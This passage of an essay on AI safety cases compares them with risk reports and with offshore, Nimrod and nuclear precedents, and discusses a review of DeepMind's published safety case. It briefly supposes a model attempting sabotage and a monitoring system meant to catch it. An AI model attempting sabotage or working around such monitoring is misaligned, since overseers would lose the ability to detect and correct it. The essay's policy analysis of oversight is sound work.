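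Greenblatt's other reason concerns the lack of a regulatory regime. He discusses the counterargument that developers should bear the burden of proof. On this view, when evidence is scarce, a company's inability to show that a system is safe is a reason to stop. If others had to show that it was dangerous, the same lack of evidence would sound like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anyone to act and thinks that concrete evidence of danger might. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing case for safety, and he would consider including a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

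Whether Greenblatt is right depends largely on the law. If a regulator could refuse a weak safety case, a company would have a strong reason to write a better one. A reader commenting on his article makes much the same point, that the choice looks different if someone evaluates the safety cases and can delay the work. But under Anthropic's draft, the government would need evidence of danger to take to court, and Greenblatt's risk reports would be more useful for that than unconvincing safety cases.

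### Lessons that carry over without a regulator

Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of older industries is no reason to use safety cases for AI unless AI developers adopt those industries' techniques. The same reasoning applies to regulators. Offshore companies had to resolve the problems HSE's assessors raised in order to operate. An AI developer could copy every technique used in the North Sea and still be free to ignore its reviewers, so HSE's record is weak evidence of how that developer's safety cases would turn out.

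The Nimrod is a closer precedent, because its safety case apparently had no outside regulator to satisfy. A developer can guard by itself against the open hazards and unread reports behind that failure by refusing to deploy a model until somebody has either resolved each recorded doubt or explained in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, and by requiring the executives who approve a release to read the argument. Barrett and colleagues would go further and let nobody accept the remaining risk while the safety case has unaddressed defeaters.

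Developers could also adopt, without any new law, the nuclear practice of tracing each requirement in the safety argument to the plant itself. For example, if a developer argues that a monitoring system would catch a model's attempts at sabotage, somebody has to check that the system covers every place where the model runs, and tell whoever wrote the argument when an engineer switches it off. Developers should also specify what would make the argument invalid. Barrett and colleagues consider this especially important for DeepMind's case, because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a model more useful, and the company is working to improve them.

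AI developers already do better than North Sea operators in one respect, because they publish much more. Steinzor objected that outsiders could not see an offshore safety case. Six part-time reviewers were able to find serious gaps in DeepMind's safety case because the company had published it online. Publication lets more people look for mistakes, but it doesn't require the company to wait for their findings. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 2025, and the review appeared ten months later.
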